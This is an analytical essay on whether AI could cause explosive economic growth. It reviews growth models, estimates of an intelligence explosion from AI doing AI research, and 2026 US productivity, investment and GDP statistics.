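Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, has built a model in which growth can become very fast while people still do a large part of the work. *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, starts from computing power, whereas Jones and Tonetti start from the history of automation. In the model, the economy spends part of its output on chips and better algorithms, which together determine how many tasks AI can do. As AI takes over more tasks, output rises, and part of the increase pays for more chips.

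Partial automation can produce fast growth even with weak links, because weak links limit how much output a given amount of automation can add, while growth also depends on how quickly the automation happens. With an elasticity of 0.5, making half the economy free doubles output. Spread over 50 years, that doubling adds about 1.4% a year, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good half-century. Over five years, it adds 15% a year. Growth would then fall back unless machines took over still more tasks, so the result could be an enormous rise in the level of output rather than a lasting rise in its growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu count a brief burst of rapid automation among the possible causes of explosive growth.

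Epoch offers GATE as an interactive simulator for exploring scenarios, and its results are best read as scenarios too. Someone has to enter how much computing power it would take to automate most work, and nobody has seen an economy do that. An answer that looks precise to the year may depend on a guess that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Growth models based on past automation avoid this guess, but they assume that past automation is a good guide to AI.

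### How fast machines take over

The speed of automation probably explains more of the disagreement than anything else. At the historical rate of 1.7% of remaining tasks a year, machines would take over half the tasks that people still do in about 40 years. At the computer industry's rate of about 4%, this would take 17 years. If it takes only five, almost any of these models produces explosive growth.

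A Bayesian Investor post argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to carry over what they learned from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data series end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect. The post predicts robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, Jones and Tonetti underestimate machines when they expect people to keep tasks such as running a kindergarten class or rewiring an old building for decades.

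The point about old data is a good one, particularly for office work, where AI systems have improved very quickly since 2023. The forecast about robots looks much weaker. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) found that robots can already perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

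Robot prices could fall much faster than they have in the past, especially if AI helps to design the robots and firms build them by the million. Even so, a firm will replace a cleaner with a robot only if the robot is cheap enough as well as able to clean. For general-purpose robots to be used across the economy by the early 2030s, prices would have to start falling faster almost immediately, and factories would have to produce robots on a scale nobody has attempted.

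### How much the remaining work holds back

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to weak links instead. AI researchers focus on systems that will soon do most tasks, while economists focus on the tasks that are left. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports from Jones's essay that, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, making half of the economy's inputs free raises GDP by only 19%. Even if that happened within five years, it would add about 3.5% a year, compared with 15% at an elasticity of 0.5.

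Bayesian Investor objects that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labour. This is correct in Jones and Tonetti's model, because growth explodes when machines can do everything. In the real world, something else would then become the weak link. Bayesian Investor suggests energy, but land and raw materials seem equally likely. These limits might be looser than the supply of human labour, because building power stations takes less time than raising and training people. But nobody can estimate the elasticity for such an economy from data on one in which people did much of the work.

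Another objection is that Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks, although new kinds of work do appear, such as computer repair, which didn't exist in 1900. They respond by treating many inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, such as tilling soil with a GPS-guided tractor instead of by hand. They also point out that if every task is essential, adding a new one could *lower* output, so the model is a poor tool for studying new products. I doubt the fixed list matters much for the next decade or two. Over a century it might matter a great deal, because people could spend their money on things that machines make well, and some of the old weak links would no longer limit output.

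Moll and Imas argue that explosive growth requires people to keep spending heavily on what machines produce. If people prefer to spend their extra income on nurses, live music and houses in good locations, the automated part of the economy becomes a smaller and smaller share of GDP, however much it produces. Measured growth would then be slower, even if people were much better off. The falling income share of computers suggests that this shift in spending has happened before.

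Weak links can also turn a failure in a small part of the economy into a large loss of output, and Jones warns that they may bring the harms from AI forward even while they delay the benefits. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely 2026) reports Jones and Tonetti's finding that making tasks worth 1% of GDP ten times as productive adds less than 1% to output, but making them a tenth as productive cuts it by 68%.

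### How much people invest

Jones and Tonetti hold investment at 20% of output. In GATE, investment responds to what AI can earn, so a promising technology attracts more money and arrives sooner. GATE's assumption is more realistic in one respect. If machines could do nearly all work, building them would be extremely profitable, and an economy that still invested only a fifth of its output would miss out on large profits. China has invested around 40% of its output for much of this century, so a much higher rate is possible.

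Moll and Imas give five conditions for double-digit growth, all of which have to hold. One is sufficient demand, because firms build capacity only if they expect someone to buy what it produces. If wages fell as machines took over, workers would have less to spend, and the owners of the machines would have to consume or invest the difference. Two other conditions are that AI automates research and that AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of what the economy produces. The conditions are not independent. Fast automation of research, for instance, would make fast automation of everything else more likely.

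Moll and Imas list ways growth could fall short. They do not single out GATE, but their list applies to it as much as to any model that predicts explosive growth. Some of these, such as weak demand, seem more likely to cause a few bad years than to stop growth for good. Their suggestion to ask how much richer people will be in 15 years before naming a growth rate may be more useful. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires growth of 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6%.

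### When a model's output counts as evidence

A simulation only calculates what its inputs and equations already imply. This is useful for finding beliefs that are inconsistent with each other, such as that AI will do nearly all work within ten years, that the remaining tasks barely matter and that growth will stay at 2%. But the resulting growth rate is only a guess if the speed of automation was guessed.

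For a model's output to count as evidence, its inputs should come from measurements made without the answer in mind. Jones and Tonetti come closer to this than most, since they take their main inputs from 70 years of data. But they fit the model to the whole period from 1950 to 2023, so its match with that period doesn't test it. A better check would be to fit it to the years before 1990 and see whether it predicts what followed, including the falling income share of computers. Their fast setting also starts with growth of more than 4%, when the US economy was actually growing at about 2%. That is fine for a thought experiment, but it doesn't describe the current US economy.

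A model should also make predictions that people can check before the outcome is obvious. Moll and Imas have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. If they win, that will count against the most extreme forecasts, but it won't distinguish growth of 3% from growth of 10%.

The rate at which firms automate human tasks would be more informative, because it differs between Jones and Tonetti's two futures, at about 1.7% a year in one and 4% in the other, and should change well before GDP does. Measuring it properly would take surveys of what workers and machines do, repeated every year or two, rather than a chatbot's estimate for each decade. The share of income going to computers is another early sign. Cheaper computing on its own pushes that share down, so if it rose strongly while prices kept falling, machines would probably be taking over new work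 faster than before.

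## Whether AI doing AI research could speed everything up

In the growth models, few things matter more than how fast machines take over work. That speed could change suddenly if AI systems did the research that produces better AI systems, because each improvement would help produce the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces this idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 called the result an intelligence explosion. The term now means a sharp acceleration of AI progress, caused by AI doing AI research, that compresses years of advances into months.

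### How the loop works

Once a company's AI systems can do research, it can run many copies of them on its computer chips, which gives it a much larger research workforce. These copies can look for better software, meaning better training methods, data and code. The same chips can then run more copies, or more capable ones, which the company can put to work on further research almost at once. AI could also help design better chips, but making them takes years, so most of the debate is about software.

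*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI running on OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The leading companies now employ thousands. The paper's 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of tests, AI systems generated about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with a limit of eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's systems, and that OpenAI would use all these chips for research and none for its customers.

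### Whether progress speeds up or fades

A larger workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The returns to research effort, *r*, measure which effect is stronger. If *r* is 1, doubling the total research effort doubles the quality of the software. If *r* is 2, it quadruples it. Chan and colleagues use this equation:

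growth rate of software quality = c × (research effort)^λ ÷ (software quality)^β

The constant c sets the starting pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *r* is λ divided by β. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as good supports twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1.

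Suppose that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements now take to double the efficiency of AI training. The months needed for later doublings depend heavily on *r*:

| Doubling of software quality | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Third | 6.8 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Fifth | 10.3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
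| Tenth | 29 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| All ten together | 136 | 45 | 17 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as good. Ten doublings take 11 years if *r* is 0.7 and less than a year and a half if *r* is 1.4. The two cases differ little at first, so with ordinary measurement errors, it might be impossible to tell them apart from the first two doublings alone.

### Estimates of r

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* from the history of three fields of AI. It measures research effort by the number of papers in each field, and results by existing estimates of how fast the field's software had become more efficient.

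| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range | Central estimate divided by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | About 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 | About 0.4 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.63 |

All three central estimates are above 1. Averaging across the fields, Chan and colleagues got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, close to the fastest path in the earlier table. If nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times faster than today within about 1.5 years of full automation. By then software would be more than 350 times as good as at the start, so the calculation also assumes that this much improvement is possible on the same chips.

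A λ of 1.40 is suspicious, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, since researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 1 and *r* is still 1.4, I calculate that the tenfold acceleration would take just under two years, so this problem alone does not change the conclusion much.

The data are a bigger problem. Counting only papers about language leaves out some of the research effort behind language models, which rely on residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of progress for each field, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

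Growth in computing power may inflate the estimates too, because some inventions work much better in large models than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. If a company discovers it and then builds much larger models, the fourfold gain looks like the result of research. During a software-driven explosion, computing power would hardly change, so most of that gain would never appear. Davidson thinks the bias is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before their training runs have grown much. Only the companies have the data to check this, and he asks them to publish it.

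Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Each year, software efficiency roughly tripled, while OpenAI's spending on computing rose 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold. Weighting computing at two-thirds of research effort and staff at one-third gives an *r* of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

### Chips for experiments

AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas as well as to run. If computing makes up two-thirds of research effort in the standard textbook formula, doubling the number of researchers without adding chips for experiments raises that effort by only 26%. Ho and Whitfill show that this divides *r* by three, which gives the last column of the table above. Every central estimate is then well below 1, and only the top of the range for language models, at 1.07, still points to an explosion.

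How large this correction should be depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out by studying how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of chips and staff as prices changed between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 yearly observations covered staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the computing used in training.

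They analysed the data in two ways and got opposite answers. In the first, research depends on people and raw computing power. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, and the firms bought so much more computing that a growing share of their spending went on it. This happens when computing is a good substitute for people. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, far above 1, so a huge AI workforce could make up for a shortage of chips.

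In the second analysis, research depends on people and on experiments close to the size of the firm's largest model. If computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest model becomes 50 times larger, a full-size experiment becomes five times as expensive. On this view, firms spent a growing share of their money on experiments even as experiments became more expensive, presumably because they could not do without them. The estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

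Neither result is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing the firms used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the firms used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, but the second analysis needs real data on that number. The first analysis uses better data, but its answer reversed when Whitfill and Wu allowed for the size of the largest model. That should have made no difference if raw computing power were the right measure. The underlying question is whether small experiments can show what will work in large models, and Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed.

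Even if research needs both people and chips, AI could accelerate it a great deal. In an earlier post, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers an elasticity of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast, which is the upper limit. That limit is very sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.5, with people and chips equally important, research could at most double in speed.

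### More researchers and better researchers

Most of these models treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates progress in *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in *efficiency*, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

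An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything else back. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks, and the AI workforce stops growing.

Tadepalli calculated one *r* for efficiency and another for capability, and the lower of the two determines the outcome. For efficiency, he divided its annual growth (0.92 in log units) by the annual growth in research staff (0.86) and got 1.07. For capability, he used METR's measurements of the length of task that AI systems can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still do. This gives an *r* of 3.45, well above the threshold.

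Both figures are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, 49% of the draws led to an explosion. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The model also leaves out the need for chips to run experiments, and including it would lower the share.

His more useful result is that efficiency growth is the input most worth measuring. Knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. An explosion never happened in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The result for capability looks less secure than one would think from the numbers, because it rests on the lengths of 96 test tasks. Real research includes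 work that is hard to turn into a test, such as deciding which problem to study.

### The time each round takes

When *r* is above 1, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which nobody expects to happen. In the earlier table, the tenth doubling at an *r* of 1.4 takes about 11 days, and all the doublings after it fit into the following five weeks. Ord shows that this result comes from treating the loop as continuous, when each round actually takes time. He calls the time each round takes the *generation time*.

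If every round of improvement takes at least, say, a month, there can be at most 12 rounds in a year, and each adds a finite amount. AI could still improve faster and faster, because each round could bring a larger gain than the last, but it could not become infinitely good by any particular date. That would require the time per round to shrink towards zero quickly enough.

Large training runs can now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Companies could partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by training more efficiently. A minimum time for each generation would still keep the loop from becoming arbitrarily fast, but it would not make the loop slow or safe. For example, if software doubled in quality twice in the first three months, four times in the next three and eight times in the three after that, it would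 be about 16,000 times as good after nine months.

The supply of data could also slow the loop. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same is true of the largest models, AI researchers would have to produce better data as well as better ideas. They can do this fairly easily in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but in biology somebody may have to run a laboratory experiment.

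### What AI does inside the companies

All these models describe what would happen after AI had taken over much of AI research. Several measurements from 2026 indicate how far this has gone, but most count what AI does rather than what it achieves.

The best-known figure is the share of code written by AI. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic it rose from a few percent of approved code in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. This measures activity, and a researcher with a coding assistant may write far more code than before, including code for experiments that were not worth running. Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that this plausibly makes each researcher more than twice as productive. If code counted for a third of a researcher's output in the textbook formula, eight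 times as much code would exactly double the output. Kwa inferred his figure from the amount of code merged, and nobody measured the research itself.

Anthropic's estimate of the share of research work done by AI is more informative. The company divided its model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. The share that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The estimate still measures activity, but it covers much more than programming and is close to what Tadepalli means by capability. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings or see which tasks remain to be automated.

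Research also requires judgement about what to try next. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. They also cite a case in which AI systems, working on their own, found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts did. That case does measure research output, but only on one problem.

In another test, models judged research proposals less well than people did. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, rather than research activity or output.

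### Has AI progress already accelerated?

If AI were speeding up research a great deal, AI itself should be improving faster. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a record of the company's progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The record covers 13 models and shows how well each predicts a sample of OpenAI's own code that was kept out of its training. The measure is log-perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts better.

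In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Log-perplexity measures research output because it shows how good the models became, but it combines the effects of human ideas, AI's ideas and additional computing power.

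*gw's Shortform* (2026), by a LessWrong user, proposes a less dramatic explanation. gw points out that the change coincided with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described as two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI had also failed to scale up its pretraining during those two years. A backlog of human research and a sudden increase in computing could together produce the same acceleration. gw treats this as the default explanation, which seems right because the faster trend covers less than a year at a single company.

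Other measures of AI progress do not show the same jump. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indexes of capability stayed on trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing out more text as they work, which a test of prediction does not measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that such a test also misses the later stage of training, in which models learn by trial and error. This omission can hide large differences in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

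AI's help with research may not have caused the earlier accelerations on the capability indexes. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, notes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company sped up once, as one would expect if both had adopted the same new method, training models to reason at length, at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports this explanation, finding that progress on three of four measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that the new training had not focused on.

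The 2026 measurements therefore give good evidence that AI does a large and growing part of AI research, but only weak evidence that this has already made AI progress much faster. Chan and colleagues think the gains have not yet reached the level needed for the loop to sustain itself, though newer systems are probably approaching it. They also point out that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can solve in hours or days. Better evidence would have to come largely from inside the companies. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover, which would directly test whether chips or ideas are the bottleneck.

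### From faster AI to a faster economy

AI research is unusually easy to speed up, because a company can test a software change quickly and use it straight away. Most other research is slower. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI systems far better than people might not speed up technological progress very much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time.

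Suppose a new drug takes four years to design and eight more to test on patients and get approved. If AI made the design work ten times as fast, the drug would arrive after 8.4 years instead of 12. AI might help more by choosing better candidates, so that fewer failed in trials, but patients would still need time to respond. After approval, a factory would have to make the drug and doctors would have to prescribe it.

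Factories also limit the loop. Chan and colleagues cite work showing that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could, in principle, cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. But the hardware half needs chip plants and power stations, so an AI system that designed a better chip in an afternoon would still have to wait for somebody to build the production line. Capable robots could shorten that wait once people had built them.

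Firms would also need to adopt the new systems. A hospital or a bank has to choose which decisions to hand over, satisfy its regulators and retrain its staff. If a much better system appeared every few weeks, some firms might put off reorganising until the pace slowed.

An intelligence explosion would probably affect office work first. By the earlier calculations, automating everything a remote worker can do would raise output by 19% to 48%. That would be larger than the effect of the internet, and it could happen within a few years, but it would be a one-time increase. For growth to stay high, machines would have to take over physical work too.

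AI's capabilities could therefore change enormously before GDP did. Under Chan and colleagues' central estimates, AI progress would become ten times as fast within 18 months of full automation, less time than it usually takes to build a chip factory.

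## What productivity and investment statistics show so far

The US economy as a whole is still growing at an ordinary pace. Output per hour worked rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, barely above its average since 1947. But investment in AI is unusually high, and it raises the same statistics that economists watch for signs that AI is making people more productive. To interpret these statistics, economists have to separate the effect of building AI from the effect of using it.

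### Output per hour

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics published the latest labour productivity figures, which cover all businesses except farms, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) on December 8. The second-quarter figure comes from *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026), a Reuters report on the release.

| Period | Growth of output per hour, annual rate |
|---|---|
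| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 and first of 2026, average implied by the other figures | About 1.3% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.9% |

The last figure is the highest since 2020, but it is an annual rate, so output per hour rose by about 1.2% during the quarter. The first estimate of the annual rate was 3.6%, and the revision changed the level of output per hour by about 0.3%. Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect, converted from TFP to output per hour, is a gain of about 0.12% a year, so the revision was as large as two or three years of that gain. Nobody could tell from these statistics whether an effect that small is present.

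Productivity growth over a full year is a better guide, and it has not been rising. *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* (Fleming, 2026) reported growth of 2.9% for the year to the first quarter of 2026, based on the first figures published for that quarter.

The 2.4% figure is almost a percentage point higher than in the 2010s and about average for the period since the Second World War. The improvement started too early for generative AI to explain all of it, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the pickup mostly predates generative AI, whose effect on overall productivity appears small so far. But they think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

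### Why total factor productivity has risen less

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth, which leaves out the gains from giving workers more equipment, has hardly sped up. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) compares the two measures across three periods, using data from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

| Period | Output per hour, growth per year | TFP, growth per year |
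|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2% |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Labour productivity growth has risen by one percentage point since 2022, but TFP growth by only 0.2 points. Most of the difference comes from investment and utilisation (how intensively firms use their workers and machines). Together these have added 1.3 points a year since 2023, nearly twice as much as before. The remaining 0.5 points come from changes in the skills and experience of the workforce.

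A bakery's utilisation rises when enough customers are queuing to keep its ovens full and its staff busy. This raises output per hour, as adding a second oven can, without anyone finding a better way to bake. Staff can only get so busy, and growth from higher utilisation or more equipment tends to fade unless technology also improves.

The most recent TFP figures look worse. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), TFP grew by 1.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but fell by 0.4% after adjusting for utilisation. These figures were calculated in August and don't reflect the strong third quarter or the later revisions to GDP, so the next ones could easily look much better.

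Adjusted TFP can fall without technology getting worse. A new data centre counts as capital as soon as it opens, even if it spends its first months training a model that nobody can buy until the following year. Firms reorganising around AI may also be on the downward part of the J-curve. In services, statisticians often infer output from revenue, so a firm that uses AI to do the same work and charge less can appear to be producing less. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve Board staff, lists this among several reasons why AI's effect on productivity is hard to measure. Weak TFP is decent evidence that AI has not yet brought a large gain, but much weaker evidence about the next ten years.

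### A test for a high-growth era

Productivity growth varies so much from quarter to quarter that it is hard to tell whether the underlying trend has changed. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), by Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster, uses a statistical model that assumes the economy is always in one of two states, with high or low average productivity growth. Changes of state are rare, and temporary ups and downs hide them. The model uses the whole history of productivity growth to estimate the probability of each state in a given quarter. One quarter of strong growth changes that probability only a little, but several years of it can change it a lot.

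With data up to the end of 2025, the model put the chance that the economy was in the high-growth state at 57% using labour productivity and 21% using TFP. Abdelrahman and Foerster concluded that neither number was high enough to show that a new era had begun.

They then repeated the test using only data for the years up to 1997. The 1990s boom was already under way, but the test put its probability well short of certainty. Both probabilities were rising, and the one based on labour productivity was higher, much as it is today. Economists at the time knew even less, because they had only the unrevised figures.

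Abdelrahman and Foerster take this as a reason for cautious optimism. The reason is fairly weak, because any surge of investment, even one that brought no lasting gains, would raise labour productivity ahead of TFP. The test also bases its definition of high growth on the past 70 years of American history, which matters more for very large impacts. The model would classify the start of an industrial revolution as a period like the late 1990s.

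### Productivity in the industries that use AI most

If AI is behind the improvement in productivity, the industries that use it most should account for much of the gain. To test this, *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, compares the share of firms in each industry that told the Census Bureau they used AI with the industry's growth in output per hour between late 2023 and mid-2025.

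Productivity tended to grow faster in industries where more firms use AI. On the best-fit line, productivity grows 1.8% a year in an industry where 5% of firms use AI and 4.8% a year in one where 20% do. But most industries are far from the line, and differences in AI use account for only 19% of the variation in growth (R² = 0.19).

The link with AI use almost disappears when we look at which industries caused the national pickup. An industry's contribution depends on its size as well as its growth, and AI use accounts for less than 3% of the differences in how industries' contributions have changed since the 2010s. Manufacturers use AI less than the information sector, which includes software publishers and data services, but manufacturing's contribution rose by more.

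Even the 19% may overstate AI's role. Firms in a fast-growing industry have more money to try new software, and software companies had rapid productivity growth long before chatbots. When Soto and colleagues sorted industries by how exposed their work is to AI, the most exposed group was growing fastest. An effect of AI should widen the gap between the groups, but the trends in all of them had been fairly steady over time.

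Some evidence points the other way. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) found that since generative AI arrived, productivity in the information sector, where one would expect an effect first, has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. Yet Li found that among the four industries with the highest AI use, only professional services contributed more to national growth in 2024 and 2025 than before the pandemic, while information, finance and education did not. Both findings can be true if the information sector is too small, or its improvement too recent, to make much difference to the national total.

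### Growth from building data centres

GDP growth looks more dramatic than productivity growth. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision to AI construction, software and consumer spending.

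The growth was lopsided. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% while investment in housing shrank by 3.3%. After the revision, business investment as a whole was growing at 16.1%, according to the Chinese financial news report *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026). Trade took 3.2 percentage points off growth in the same quarter, partly because so much of the equipment comes from Asia.

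GDP measures only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports when they calculate it. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported chips and servers, investment rises by $100 million but GDP rises by only $40 million.

Soto and colleagues made this correction for the whole country. They added the contributions to growth from software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracted net imports of computers and parts. They scaled those imports down to exclude consumer goods. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their results in percentage points of annualised growth. The figure for total investment in early 2026 can be calculated from the other two.

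| Quarter | AI-related investment | Net imports | Contribution to growth | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 | 0.2% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 | 2.1% |

News reports often give AI's *share* of growth instead, which can be very misleading. That share was higher in late 2025, when the economy barely grew and AI supplied over half of the growth, than in early 2026, when AI contributed five times as much growth. Estimates of the share for 2025 ranged from "basically zero" (the chief economist of Goldman Sachs) to 92% for the first half of the year (Jason Furman of Harvard). Gizmodo's *AI added basically zero to US economic growth last year* quotes both.

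Much of the disagreement over AI's contribution to growth is about definitions. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley (2026) estimated AI's share of US growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026. It was 50% counting all information-processing equipment, 44% counting only computers, software and data centres, and 36% after subtracting imports. The economy grew by about 2.1% that year, so the 36% share is roughly 0.75 percentage points of growth, very close to the Federal Reserve staff's estimate for the first quarter.

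That number is probably still too high an estimate of what AI investment has added, because it includes ordinary office computers and software that firms would have bought anyway. AI investment may also be displacing other projects. Knightley points out that business investment outside technology fell year over year for six consecutive quarters up to early 2026. But the boom has made shareholders richer, and he estimates their extra spending at about 0.4% of GDP.

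Investment also adds to *growth* only while it is rising. According to a newspaper column quoted in The Dangerous Economist's *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy* (2026), Morgan Stanley expected the five biggest data-centre companies to invest more than $800 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, or 3.3% of GDP. The increase of about $300 billion would add at most 0.9 percentage points to growth in 2027, before subtracting imports. If the companies invested $1.1 trillion again in 2028, their investment would add nothing to that year's growth, and if they cut back to $800 billion, it would reduce growth.

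### Growth from using AI

The gain from using AI could last much longer, but the national accounts don't record it separately. If a law firm drafts contracts in half the time with AI, the benefit might appear as higher profits, lower fees for a client in another industry, or shorter working days for the firm's lawyers. Shorter working days wouldn't raise GDP.

Surveys of firms come closest to measuring AI's effect on productivity directly. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that many firms use AI but few use it deeply. The executives believed that AI had raised productivity and expected larger gains to come, but the improvement they reported was bigger than the one the economists could find in measures such as revenue. Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*,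 reports the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's explanation that extra output arrives after a delay. That may be right, but executives may also overestimate the gains from a technology they have just paid for.

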